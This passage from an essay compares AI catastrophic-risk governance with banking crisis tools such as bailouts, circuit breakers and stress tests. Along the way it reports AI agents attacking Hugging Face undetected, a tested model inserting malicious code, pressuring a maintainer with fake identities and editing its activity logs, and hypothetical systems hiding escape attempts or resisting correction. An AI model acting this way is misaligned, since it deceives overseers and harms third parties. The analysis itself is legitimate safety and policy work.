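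Wentworth replied that training would select for answers that make Yunna look as though she had searched her own mind for faults, rather than for actually doing so, and such answers may be easier to produce. Harms compares her to an algebra student. A teacher can't see inside the student's head, but can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for essays, and each good result is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth thinks this approach usually fails in practice because people aren't measuring what they think they are. The case of Lehman Brothers supports his view, since the bank reported a healthy capital ratio shortly before it went bankrupt.

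Harms's best point is that a takeover is also a behaviour. If Yunna behaves well in the laboratory where the developers work on her, they will survive to continue the work, even if she would behave badly elsewhere. They need her to behave well only while conditions stay similar. This makes a slow, enclosed programme much safer than one in which a company keeps making the system more capable and putting it to new uses.

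### Will there be a warning shot?

If every dangerous failure appeared first in a system too weak to do great damage, developers would get a warning shot before the critical try. Christiano gives some reasons to expect warnings. In *What failure looks like*, he imagines an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, or an automated police system that resists being switched off. He also argues that training discourages systems from concealing their abilities, because it rewards impressive work, so developers should see slightly less impressive achievements before the most dangerous ones. This is a better reason to expect warning of systems' abilities than of their aims, since a system could work as hard as possible and still hide its aims.

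A sceptic can object that a system is either too weak to fail in the dangerous way or clever enough to hide it. Suppose that, on a capability scale of 100, a system starts trying to escape control at 40, can hide its attempts at 60 and could take over at 90. Developers who raise capability ten points at a time will see the systems at 40 and 50 try to escape and fail. Developers who go from 30 to 60 in one step will see nothing wrong before they build the system at 90. If systems can already hide their attempts at 35, even developers who take small steps will get no warning. So the objection is right if concealment comes early or the steps are large, and neither is certain.

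A warning is more likely if AI systems differ in how they estimate their chances of a successful takeover. Suppose an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, but a system will try only if it thinks the chance is above 90 per cent. Systems that judge their chances accurately will wait, so the first to try will be one that badly overestimated them. It will fail 70 per cent of the time and reveal the danger. But copies of one model might all make the same estimate. Good monitoring could also lead accurate systems to wait longer, which would make them more likely to succeed when they act.

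The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of control without doing irrecoverable harm, so some containment failures appear early enough to serve as warnings. Other kinds may not, and the failures that systems hide are the least likely to be recorded.

### Whether anyone would act on a warning

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that warnings would not help much. In his 2022 post *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he treats COVID-19 as a practice run. Before the pandemic, some experts already worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them. The pandemic killed millions of people, but governments did not agree to ban this research, even though few scientists do it and no large industry backs it. Soares concludes that governments will not coordinate on AI either, since AI has enormous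 commercial support and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

Readers replied that governments sometimes respond strongly. They cited the aftermath of the 11 September attacks, the repair of computers before 2000 and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons. In the last two cases, governments acted before a disaster. A defender of Soares answered that controlling AGI would be harder than any of these. COVID-19 is also an imperfect test, because nobody has established whether a laboratory caused it. The post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could blame millions of deaths on a big technology company's laboratory.

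There was some response on viruses, but it came late. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States now seems inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, more than five years after the pandemic began, with little coordination elsewhere. Warnings might change companies sooner than governments. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incidents of 2026, but that was one company pausing for weeks, far short of the halt that Soares wants.

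Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that people would draw the wrong lesson. They expect any disaster humanity survives to come from a fairly weak AI, so it may not look like evidence about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies might say the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Finance has a precedent. Congress answered Enron's hidden debts mainly with rules for auditors and company boards, and banks' use of similar vehicles was growing again within a few years.

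Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a warning helps most if people have already prepared a response. After the 11 September attacks, some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the opportunity to do so, although the attackers were based mainly in Afghanistan. Romano blames bad financial laws on governments' habit of adopting ready-made proposals, while Yudkowsky and Soares see the same habit as a reason to have a good proposal ready. Both views can be right, because a hurried government will use whatever is available.

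Learning from a warning also requires understanding what failed. A fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, and NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't diagnose failures in this way, and just retrain the system until the bad behaviour becomes rare. That was somewhat too strong by August 2026, when OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour to faulty rewards in training. But OpenAI's account explained how the behaviour might have arisen, and was much less exact than NASA's diagnosis.

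*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists qualities that make a warning effective, including being early enough to act on, making a strong impression, and being sudden and unexpected. The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 was early and sudden, but it made little impression on the public because ordinary people lost nothing. Frequent small AI incidents could also fail as warnings because people may get used to them. Christiano adds that if developers are good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to frighten people before a very large one.

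### Loss of control without a single failure

Some researchers expect no decisive moment that a warning could come before. Bostrom distinguishes "bangs", or sudden disasters, from "whimpers", in which a civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value. In the first half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes something similar on a smaller scale. People hand more decisions to systems that pursue faulty proxies, and gradually lose the ability to steer. Many people get richer in the process, so even the well-informed disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that stops handing over decisions falls behind its rivals.

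A critical step can also look like a success. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator passes every test, and he publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have answered correctly if he had asked. No failure occurs until after the plans are public, when nobody can take them back.

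Slow financial build-ups resemble a gradual loss of control to AI systems in some ways. Between 1997 and 2006, rising house prices made borrowers, lenders and investors feel richer, and a lender that kept strict standards lost business. But a build-up of debt usually ends at a definite time, when somebody asks for their money back and does not get it. Silicon Valley Bank quietly carried losses on its securities for months before its depositors exposed them in two days. People who had slowly lost control to AI systems might have no equivalent demand to make. Christiano imagines military leaders who find out they have lost control only when their automated forces ignore an order, by which time it may be too late to respond.

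A slow loss also gives people more time to correct it. Carlsmith compares two AI agents that escape and seek power in different countries. People are more likely to have dealt with the first before the second begins if the attempts are six months apart than if they are a few days apart. The extra time helps only if people recognise the problem and are willing to act. American regulators knew in the early 1980s that savings and loan associations were losing money, but many insolvent ones were still open at the end of the decade.

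## Sharing losses and stepping in after a failure

American regulators left many insolvent savings and loan associations open through the 1980s, and the country could still cover the losses. Finance can survive mistakes of this size partly because the law sets an order in which people bear the loss after a failure, and because central banks and governments can step in before the damage spreads. AI developers could copy some of these arrangements, but others work only because of what money and banks are like.

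### Who bears the loss

Suppose a bank has loans worth 100 and owes 80 to insured depositors and 15 to bondholders, who have lent to it without insurance or collateral. The remaining 5 is its owners' capital. When the loans lose value, the owners lose their money first and the bondholders next. If the loss exceeds 20, the deposit insurance fund covers the rest. American banks pay premiums into this fund, so other banks share the cost.

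| Loss on the loans | Owners | Bondholders | Insurance fund | Taxpayers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 25, with a government rescue | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, the government puts in 20 so that the bank can repay everyone it owes. This moves losses of 15 from the bondholders and 5 from the other banks to taxpayers, but the total loss stays the same. A government may still choose to do this, because investors who see one bank's bondholders lose everything may stop lending to other banks.

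An insurance fund can also run out. The American fund fell below zero in 2009, and the agency that runs it made banks pay about three years' premiums in advance. Healthy banks therefore paid for the failed ones during a slump, when they could least afford it.

Many people who never dealt with the bank also lose work or customers in the recession. By Laeven and Valencia's figures, lost output in the median rich-country crisis was nearly five times the direct cost to the government. Even if banks caused only half of that loss, the public paid more through the recession than through the government budget.

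### The bill for 2008

Weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, Congress authorised the US Treasury to spend $700 billion on the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The Congressional Budget Office published the program's final accounts (CBO, 2024) after the Treasury got back the last of its investments in September 2023.

| Who received the money | Paid out | Final result for the government |
| --- | --- | --- |
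| Banks, through the main programme | $205 billion | Gain of $16 billion |
| Citigroup and Bank of America, extra help | $40 billion | Gain of $8 billion |
| The insurer AIG | $68 billion | Cost of $15 billion |
| Carmakers | $80 billion | Cost of $12 billion |
| Partnerships that bought securities | $19 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| Programmes to prevent foreclosures | $31 billion | Cost of $31 billion |
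| Total, with smaller programmes | $444 billion | Cost of $31 billion |

The government made money on the banks but recovered none of what it spent on struggling homeowners. This was mostly because the banks had to repay its investments with dividends and interest, while the mortgage aid consisted of grants. The total cost was near the low end of what officials had thought possible in 2008.

*Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas, 2019) estimates that all the American bailouts of the 2008 financial crisis, of which TARP was only one part, had a direct cost of about $500 billion, or 3.5 per cent of output in 2009. According to MIT Sloan, Lucas's method counts the full range of gains and losses the government might have faced, and treats bearing that risk as a cost.

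Suppose the government puts 100 into a failing bank, with a 90 per cent chance of getting back 110 and a 10 per cent chance of getting nothing. If the bank recovers, the government reports a profit of 10. But a private investor might have paid only 70 for the same claim, because the investor could lose everything in the middle of a slump. The bank received 100 for something worth 70, so it got a subsidy of 30 whether or not the government later made a profit.

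Cash accounts can also be incomplete. When the Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* reviewed 23 programmes, the government still had about $280 billion invested in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Lucas found that the largest direct beneficiaries of the rescue were the unsecured creditors of financial firms, who correspond to the bondholders in the first table. They had chosen which firms to lend to, and the rescue spared them most of the consequences.

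### Nearly two thousand interventions

Governments have rescued banks for a very long time. Metrick and Schmelzing (2021), in *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space*, compiled a database of what authorities did. Its first version, *Banking-Crisis Interventions, 1257-2019*, begins in the thirteenth century, when the government of Genoa closed several banks. The revised version adds a Roman crisis of AD 33, in which the Senate appointed a banking commission and the state handed out 100 million sesterces to struggling debtors. It now covers 1,946 interventions in 143 countries. These are the main kinds:

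| Kind of intervention | What the authority does | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lending | Lends the bank cash to replace money that is leaving | 28.9% |
| Guarantees | Promises to repay the bank's depositors or other lenders if it cannot | 16.3% |
| Capital injections | Buys part of the bank, which gives it more capital to absorb losses | 14.8% |
| Rules | Closes banks for a few days, suspends withdrawals or relaxes requirements | 14.4% |
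| Restructuring | Merges or winds up the bank, or makes its creditors accept losses | 13.0% |
| Asset management | Takes bad loans off the bank's hands | 4.2% |

Before 1945, more than half of all interventions were loans or changes to the rules. Since 1972, capital injections have been the most common. A loan is enough for a sound bank that has run short of cash, but capital also helps a bank that has made large losses, so governments now take on more of the risk.

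They also step in more often. Metrick and Schmelzing count 71 interventions in 1931 and a record 172 in 2008. Schmelzing's slides for the Dallas Fed give an average of 4.5 a year in the main advanced economies before 1950 and 13 a year since 1960. Some of this increase may come from how the researchers counted. Outside well-known crises, they included post-war interventions in advanced economies of at least $50 million. American prices rose about thirteenfold between 1946 and 2019, the last year in the database, so later interventions could be much smaller in real terms and still be counted.

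It is hard to tell from the database whether rescues work, because governments intervene most in the worst crises. But the researchers found 455 episodes in which a government intervened and no standard list records a crisis. They projected each country's income per head for five years from its earlier growth, then added up the yearly gaps between actual and projected income. On average, income fell short of the projection by 12.7 per cent after recognised crises and by 4.3 per cent after the unrecorded episodes, and was 4.9 per cent above it after ordinary years.

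Intervention may have stopped some of these episodes from becoming full crises. Alternatively, historians may have missed a number of small crises, or nothing much may have been wrong. The rescues of March 2023 could be among the successful interventions. Metrick and Schmelzing find in *The March 2023 Bank Interventions in Long-Run Context* that interventions of that size and mix usually came before systemic trouble, but Laeven and Valencia record no systemic crisis in the United States or Switzerland that year.

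### Why a weekend was enough for Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was a large American investment bank that relied on short-term loans. In the week of 10 March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing them, and its cash fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion by Thursday night. On Friday the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it enough to stay open until the markets closed. By Sunday evening JPMorgan Chase had agreed to buy it, and the Federal Reserve had agreed to lend about $29 billion against mortgage assets that JPMorgan did not want to take on alone. Bear Stearns's creditors got their money, and its shareholders eventually got $10 a share, down from more than $170 fourteen months earlier.

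The rescue worked because four conditions held:

- The loss was in money. A central bank can create money, and a government can take it from one group and give it to another.
- The firm wanted help. Its directors could accept the sale or file for bankruptcy on Monday.
- The authority held what it needed, which was the money, the legal power to lend and a way to bring the other banks to the table.
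- There was time. Markets were shut from Friday evening, so nobody could sell or withdraw while officials negotiated.

Governments sometimes change the law overnight when it hinders their response to a crisis. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) cites the emergency measures Switzerland used to deal with Credit Suisse. Private bankers can also coordinate a rescue, as J. P. Morgan did in New York in 1907 by persuading other banks to help contain a panic.

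Even within finance, AI may leave less time to step in. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a trading system to buy when it rates a shock as mild, which calms the market, and to sell as fast as it can when it calculates that its owner's survival is at stake. There would then be fewer small crises and worse large ones. A panic that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, and a bank's system might sell everything before the bank's head could answer a call from the Federal Reserve chair.

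### The same conditions in AI

AI failures differ so much that a single answer would be misleading. Four kinds cover most of the range. The first is a faulty product that its developer still runs on its own computers. The second is a runaway agent, a system that goes beyond what its developer authorised. The third involves a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have been published, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. The fourth is a system that acts to prevent people from correcting it.

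| Condition | Faulty product | Runaway agent | Released weights | System that resists correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money can make good the loss | Usually | Partly | Depends on what users do with the model | Not if the harm is irrecoverable |
| The failing party accepts help | Yes | The developer does, but the agent may not | The developer does, but some users may not | No |
| Someone holds the means to stop it | Yes | Yes, while it runs on computers that the developer controls | No | Perhaps, if people notice soon enough |
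| There is time | Usually | Sometimes | More time does not bring the copies back | The system may choose the moment |

A faulty product meets all four conditions better than a bank does. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company restored the earlier version within days, without needing a buyer, loan or vote. Withdrawing a bad product stops further harm, though money cannot fully compensate for some harms it has already caused, such as encouraging someone to stop taking medicine.

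The main difficulty with runaway agents is finding out in time. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI could have switched them off at any moment, but it did not realise for eleven days that the agents were its own. Agents can also interfere with the evidence. Brunnermeier describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, a model from Anthropic tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A bank may hide losses too, but it usually has to reveal them when it needs money.

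A central bank can withdraw its money from the economy, but a developer cannot withdraw model weights that thousands of strangers have copied. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a file-sharing site about a week after the company had offered them to approved researchers. Brunnermeier notes that Chinese models with open weights have since come close to the performance of the best Western ones, so the models that nobody can recall include very capable ones. The remaining option is to defend against misuse, for example by repairing the software that such a model could attack. Defenders at least face a model that stays the same unless somebody modifies it.

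Bear Stearns's directors were relieved to hear from the Federal Reserve, but an AI system might resist correction. Brunnermeier mentions a proposal to build systems that treat their instructions as incomplete evidence of what people want. Such a system would have a reason to accept correction, because the correction would help it learn what they want. A system that took its goal as complete would have no such reason. Developers would have to get this working before a failure, though, because nobody could add it to a system that was already resisting.

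### Liability and insurance for smaller losses

Most AI failures so far have caused losses that money can cover, and a system like the one for banks could handle these. The developer's own wealth would absorb losses first, as a bank's capital does. Its insurer would pay next, and a fund that all developers contribute to could cover larger claims. American law handles nuclear accidents in roughly this way. Each operator buys insurance, all operators contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, and the law limits what they owe in total.

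Liability law decides whether the developer has to pay. The European Union's revised rules on product liability, due to apply from December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. This gives developers a reason to fix faults they might otherwise leave customers to deal with.

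Insurance works well when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the companies use unrelated systems, claims will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Few insurers could afford that. Brunnermeier warns of the same problem for banks that rely on a few models.

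Liability also gives a developer too little reason to prevent harm beyond what it owns. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. A bank's owners can likewise lose only their 5 when the bank loses 25. Regulators require banks to hold more capital partly for this reason, and could ask AI developers to hold reserves or buy a minimum amount of insurance. These measures would share a loss of $1 billion quite well, but would do nothing about a loss that left nobody alive to compensate.

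### What a rescue does to the lesson

People learn to be careful by losing money, so a rescue weakens the lesson and creates moral hazard. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing within a year, and its bondholders would lose half their money if it did. They should ask for about 1 per cent in extra interest. If the bank doubles its risk, they should ask for 2 per cent, which gives the bank a reason to hold back. If they believe that the government would rescue the bank four times out of five, they need only 0.2 per cent extra at first and 0.4 per cent after the risk doubles, so the penalty for doubling the risk falls from 1 percentage point to 0.2.

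Officials rescued Bear Stearns in March 2008 and let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt six months later, which allows a rough test of whether rescues make lenders careless. If they do, lenders should have worried less about the remaining investment banks after March. The cost of insuring Lehman's debt did fall sharply after the rescue, and one American money market fund still held $785 million of that debt on the day Lehman failed.

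But there is another explanation for the calm. On the weekend of the Bear Stearns rescue, the Federal Reserve also began lending directly to investment banks, which made a run on Lehman less likely. Lehman had made its worst property investments before March, so the rescue could not have caused them, though older rescues might already have led managers and lenders to expect help. The evidence fits moral hazard among lenders in Lehman's last six months, but the evidence on whether moral hazard caused the losses is weak.

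Lehman's failure should also have taught lenders to be careful, and it quickly did. They pulled their money from other firms, and a fund that held Lehman's debt could not repay its investors in full, which set off a run on similar funds. On 16 September, the day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, so lenders learned almost immediately that the government might let one large firm fail but would save the next.

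Comparing Bear Stearns with Lehman cannot settle the question, because Lehman was bigger and the markets were weaker by September. Officials also say they had no choice, since nobody would buy Lehman and it lacked the collateral for a legal loan, though some economists dispute the point about collateral. Even so, the sequence illustrates why a promise never to rescue is hard to believe. Brunnermeier argues that officials must decide so quickly, and with so little information, that they cannot tell an insolvent firm from one that is only short of cash. In his account, officials stepped in whenever serious trouble appeared, in 2008 and again at Silicon Valley Bank.

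Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that a decision made during one rescue changes how private firms will act in the next crisis. Congress tried to limit the harm from large failures without encouraging firms to count on a rescue. The Dodd-Frank Act allows regulators to take over a large failing firm, keep its essential business running, and make its owners and creditors bear the losses. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, though, regulators relied on an older legal exception to protect its uninsured depositors.

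The trade-off also applies to AI. A government that promised to pay for the damage from AI accidents would make them easier to survive but give developers less reason to prevent them. But governments may be unable to limit the losses from the worst accidents, and the fear of ruin restrains a developer only if it believes the danger is real. Lehman's managers knew that bankruptcy would ruin them but still misjudged the danger.

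### Circuit breakers and kill switches

If an AI system goes wrong in a financial market, the obvious response is to stop it. Exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too far. Brunnermeier accepts that they have worked since the crash of 1987, because they give people time to understand what is happening and step in as buyers. A kill switch would go further and shut down the AI traders. In his Jackson Hole paper, he calls both "partly an illusion" if AI agents come to understand people much better than people understand them.

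Agents could exploit a circuit breaker by selling faster as the price approaches the limit, triggering a pause to trap their rivals, or taking positions that pay off when trading reopens. A kill switch could interrupt a trading strategy partway through. Suppose a bank's system has bought $1 billion of shares and is halfway through a second trade that protects it against a fall in price. Shutting the system down leaves the bank holding the shares with half the protection. If AI systems also supply most of the buying and selling, the market may have hardly any buyers left when officials pull the switch. Danielsson and Uthemann doubted in 2024 that kill switches would be workable in most cases, because nobody can be sure that the rest of the system would keep functioning.

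Requiring a person to approve large trades does not fully solve this. Brunnermeier thinks people will approve trades blindly if they have too many to review or cannot understand them. The firm then has somebody to blame, but no more control. His preferred remedy is a separate, slower market in which people trade without AI. It would make trading less efficient in normal times, but essential business could move there if officials had to switch off the market that uses AI.

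Brunnermeier differs more from Danielsson and Uthemann on rescues. Danielsson and Uthemann would have central banks announce in advance when they will lend or buy, so that the response is automatic. If a central bank promises to buy at 90, no system has a reason to sell at 91 for fear that the price will reach 70, and the bank may never have to buy anything. They concede that traders could exploit a badly designed promise, but Brunnermeier worries more about this. He imagines agents taking risks that leave the central bank no choice but to help, with officials recognising this only afterwards.

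In his discussion of the paper, Rajan questioned its picture of people facing AI alone. Regulators and central banks will have AI too, so the contest may be between people with AI on both sides. Besides the collateral and personal stakes that lenders and firms already use to handle unpredictable people, he pointed to limits on position size. These tools work without anyone understanding the borrower's reasoning, which makes them more robust than a switch that officials have to press at the right moment, but they all limit the damage in advance.

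Brunnermeier wants users to be able to move easily from one company's model to another's, so that switching one off does less harm. Rajan replied that this would reduce the concentration of ownership but could make the models more alike. Moving to another model doesn't help if it has the same fault.

These arguments mostly concern a future in which people depend heavily on AI agents they do not understand. Today's developers can and do withdraw their models. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. OpenAI took a few days to reverse the GPT-4o update, and its pauses in 2026 show that a company can also stop training. Withdrawing a model that runs only on the developer's computers is technically easier than closing a bank, because the developer can stop every copy at the same time.

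The cost of switching a model off matters more than the technical difficulty of doing so. Suppose a developer sees signs of a fault that would do $10 billion of harm if real. If switching the model off costs $100 million, the developer should do so when it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the fault is real. If hospitals and banks have come to rely on the model, and switching it off costs $5 billion, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. By the time the developer is that certain, much of the harm may have happened.

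Ordinary users, as well as hospitals and banks, can come to depend on a model. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. So many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. The removal was not a safety fix, but the episode shows how quickly users can make a model hard to remove. Brunnermeier proposes that central banks test for such dependence by assuming that a widely used model suddenly disappears, and checking whether banks could keep operating by switching to a rival or returning to an older version.

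## Testing and safety margins set before a failure

Working out whether banks could cope if a widely used AI model vanished is a form of stress test. Bank supervisors have used stress tests since 2009 to find weak banks before they fail. If stress tests work, they have made finance less dependent on trial and error, and AI developers might be able to use similar tests to do the same in their field.

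### How a stress test works

Supervisors first choose a scenario. In 2012 the Federal Reserve assumed that unemployment would peak at 13 per cent, share prices would halve and house prices would fall by a further 21 per cent, according to beSpacific's *Speech by Federal Reserve Chairman Bernanke on fostering financial stability*. Supervisors then estimate what each type of loan would lose, add the bank's earnings over the same period, and work out how much capital would remain. The table shows this calculation for an invented bank with $100 billion in loans.

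| Step | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Capital at the start | 10 |
| Loss of 4 per cent on $50 billion of mortgages | −2 |
| Loss of 10 per cent on $40 billion of company loans | −4 |
| Loss of 20 per cent on $10 billion of credit-card debt | −2 |
| Earnings before losses | +3 |
| Capital left | 5 |
| Dividends the bank plans to pay | −1 |
| Capital left after dividends | 4 |

Suppose the bank has to keep capital of at least 4.5 per cent of its loans, or $4.5 billion. It would pass without a dividend but fails with the one it plans. It has to halve the dividend or raise another $0.5 billion now, while its loans are still sound. In the real tests, regulators use the results to decide whether banks can increase dividends or buy back their own shares, as Philstar's *Bernanke notes stress tests show stronger banks* (2013) explains. Since 2020 the projected fall in a large American bank's capital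 has also determined part of its capital requirement.

A capital buffer is extra capital above the minimum, which a bank can use up in a slump. Under Basel III, one of these buffers should grow in good times. Supervisors compare total borrowing, as a share of national output, with its long-run trend. If the gap between them is g percentage points, the suggested buffer is

2.5% × (g − 2) ÷ 8,

with no buffer when g is below 2 and a maximum of 2.5 per cent when g is above 10. If borrowing stands at 150 per cent of output and the trend is 144, the gap is 6 and the buffer is 1.25 per cent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital. National authorities can depart from the formula, but it gives them a reason to demand more capital in a boom, when a long quiet record would tempt them to demand less.

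### The evidence from 2009 and 2020

The first big test began in February 2009, in the middle of the crisis. American supervisors examined the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets (Bernanke 2009, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*). Assuming a deeper recession than most forecasters expected, they projected losses of about $600 billion by the end of 2010. *Bank Stress Test Results Released* (2009), a blog post that quotes the official overview, reports that nearly all the firms had enough total capital, but ten relied too heavily on capital other than common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money. By November those ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity, the Dallas Fed (2009) reported.

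Bernanke later called the test "one of the critical turning points in the crisis", but he was judging his own programme, and other things were also helping. Share prices had begun to recover in March, two months before the results came out, and the Treasury had promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise it privately. Share prices did move unusually when supervisors published the results, which suggests that investors learned something from them. By 2013 the biggest banks had collectively doubled their cushions against losses, according to CBS News' *Fed chief Bernanke*.

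The pandemic in March 2020 was the first large shock after the reforms. Companies drew hundreds of billions of dollars on their credit lines within weeks, and no large American bank failed. Unemployment reached 14.7 per cent in April, but the Federal Reserve's harshest scenario that year had assumed a peak of 10 per cent. In June the Fed tested the banks again with three pandemic scenarios. In the worst, their combined capital ratio fell from 12.0 to 7.7 per cent, still well above the minimum, although several banks came close to it.

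These results are encouraging, but governments also paid households and companies very large sums, which prevented most of the loan losses. The banks showed they could meet a sudden demand for cash, but they did not have to absorb the losses described in the scenarios. Britain also got some use from its growing buffer. The Bank of England cut it from 1 per cent to zero on 11 March and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending. The Federal Reserve had never raised its buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release.

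### Shocks that testers leave out

A stress test covers only the shocks its designers include. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their regulator's tests for years before 2008. The harshest scenario had house prices falling by 13 per cent, but actual prices fell by about 18 per cent. The regulator had also never updated the loss estimates in its model as lending standards changed. The two companies eventually took about $191 billion of public money.

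Testers can also leave out a shock they have thought of. In July 2010 Ireland's two largest banks passed a Europe-wide test, and within four months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The testers had assumed banks would lose money on government bonds held for trading, but not on bonds they meant to keep. Assuming larger losses would have implied that a euro-area government might default, and officials were insisting that none would. The American scenario for 2022 had a similar gap, because it assumed interest rates would fall.

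Capital partly makes up for this, because it absorbs losses whatever their cause. Banks that had raised capital to survive a property crash could use it in a pandemic.

### Barnard's lessons for AI

Nathan Barnard, a researcher on AI governance, studied bank stress tests for ideas about regulating AI and discussed them on a podcast. He favours an AI regulator built like a central bank, with technical experts who are independent of the government and can act quickly. The 2009 test supports his point about speed, because supervisors did not have to wait for Congress to pass a new law.

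Barnard was also struck that countries did not compete to offer the easiest test. The major central banks all adopted strict tests, even though banks move business to places with looser rules, which gave each country some reason to go easy on its own banks. This is a hopeful precedent for AI, but central bankers shared an aim, and governments that see AI as a contest may not share one.

How predictable a test is can matter as much as how strict it is. The Federal Reserve long kept its stress-test models private and changed the scenarios every year so that banks could not arrange their loans to suit the test. Before 2008, rating agencies helped banks design mortgage securities that would earn high ratings. An AI developer that knows exactly which questions an auditor will ask could train its model on them.

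Stress tests may show that people can anticipate failures, but governments adopted them only after a very expensive one. Barnard concedes that financial rules written before a crisis have a poor record, and he is not confident that AI regulation would come before a bad warning shot. He also accepts that a regulator of this kind might not cope if AI systems began improving themselves rapidly.

### Mehta's system of reports and buffers

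Mehta has designed the most detailed version of these ideas for AI. The system covers models that developers use internally, and it begins with reports to a government clearing house. A company's own testers, hired outsiders, independent researchers and government evaluators could all report four kinds of problem:

- abilities that could help someone attack computers or make weapons
- signs that a model is acquiring resources, copying itself or avoiding oversight
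- security breaches, such as theft of a model
- alignment faults, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour

The clearing house would rank the reports by severity and look for the same fault at several companies before passing the reports to the specialist groups. Companies would not have to hand over model weights or trade secrets.

Three measures would then decide how tightly a company has to control a model. Effective compute-at-risk is the product described earlier, training computation × autonomy × reach. Cumulative red-team hours measure how thoroughly people have attacked the model to find its faults:

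red-team hours = Σ (h × ι × α),

where each group of testers contributes its hours h, multiplied by a weight ι for its independence and a weight α for its access to the model. The alignment robustness score runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and uses tools with restraint, both under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

Mehta works through a hypothetical example, with invented inputs and thresholds, of a model that about 400 researchers use inside one company. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, autonomy is 0.70, and reach is 0.15, because the model can write to a software pipeline that products depend on. Multiplying these gives about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so regulators use the top of the plausible ranges for autonomy and reach, 0.85 and 0.25. That gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, above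 the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest controls begin. The company could have stayed in a lower tier by proving that its central estimates were right, which gives it a reason to disclose more.

| Testers of the invented model | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's own team, full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team, able to retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
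| Government institute, limited access | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the model is 412 short. Its robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The company would have to suspend the model's access to the pipeline, stop adding users and tools, and submit to an independent evaluation.

The government institute could make up the missing 412 hours by working 412 hours with full access, or 1,030 with its present access. The company's own team could also make them up in about 1,370 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Mehta would discount repeated tests of the same weakness, but the formula still lets a company meet much of the requirement by testing itself. Because the formula counts effort, an hour of testing that finds a serious fault adds as much as an hour that finds nothing.

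The controls would tighten as capability rises. Regulators would track benchmark results and how fast compute-at-risk is growing across the largest developers, much as bank supervisors track borrowing. They would have to respond publicly to a surge but could choose how. If a model crossed a danger threshold announced in advance, controls could tighten immediately. Mehta would relax them in calmer periods, partly because he thinks rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive changes of government.

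Compute-at-risk, the main measure, could miss a danger that grows across the whole industry, because Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous, the most autonomous one would still score 1, and compute-at-risk would not change unless training computation also grew. The benchmarks might still show the change.

### What capital can do that these measures cannot

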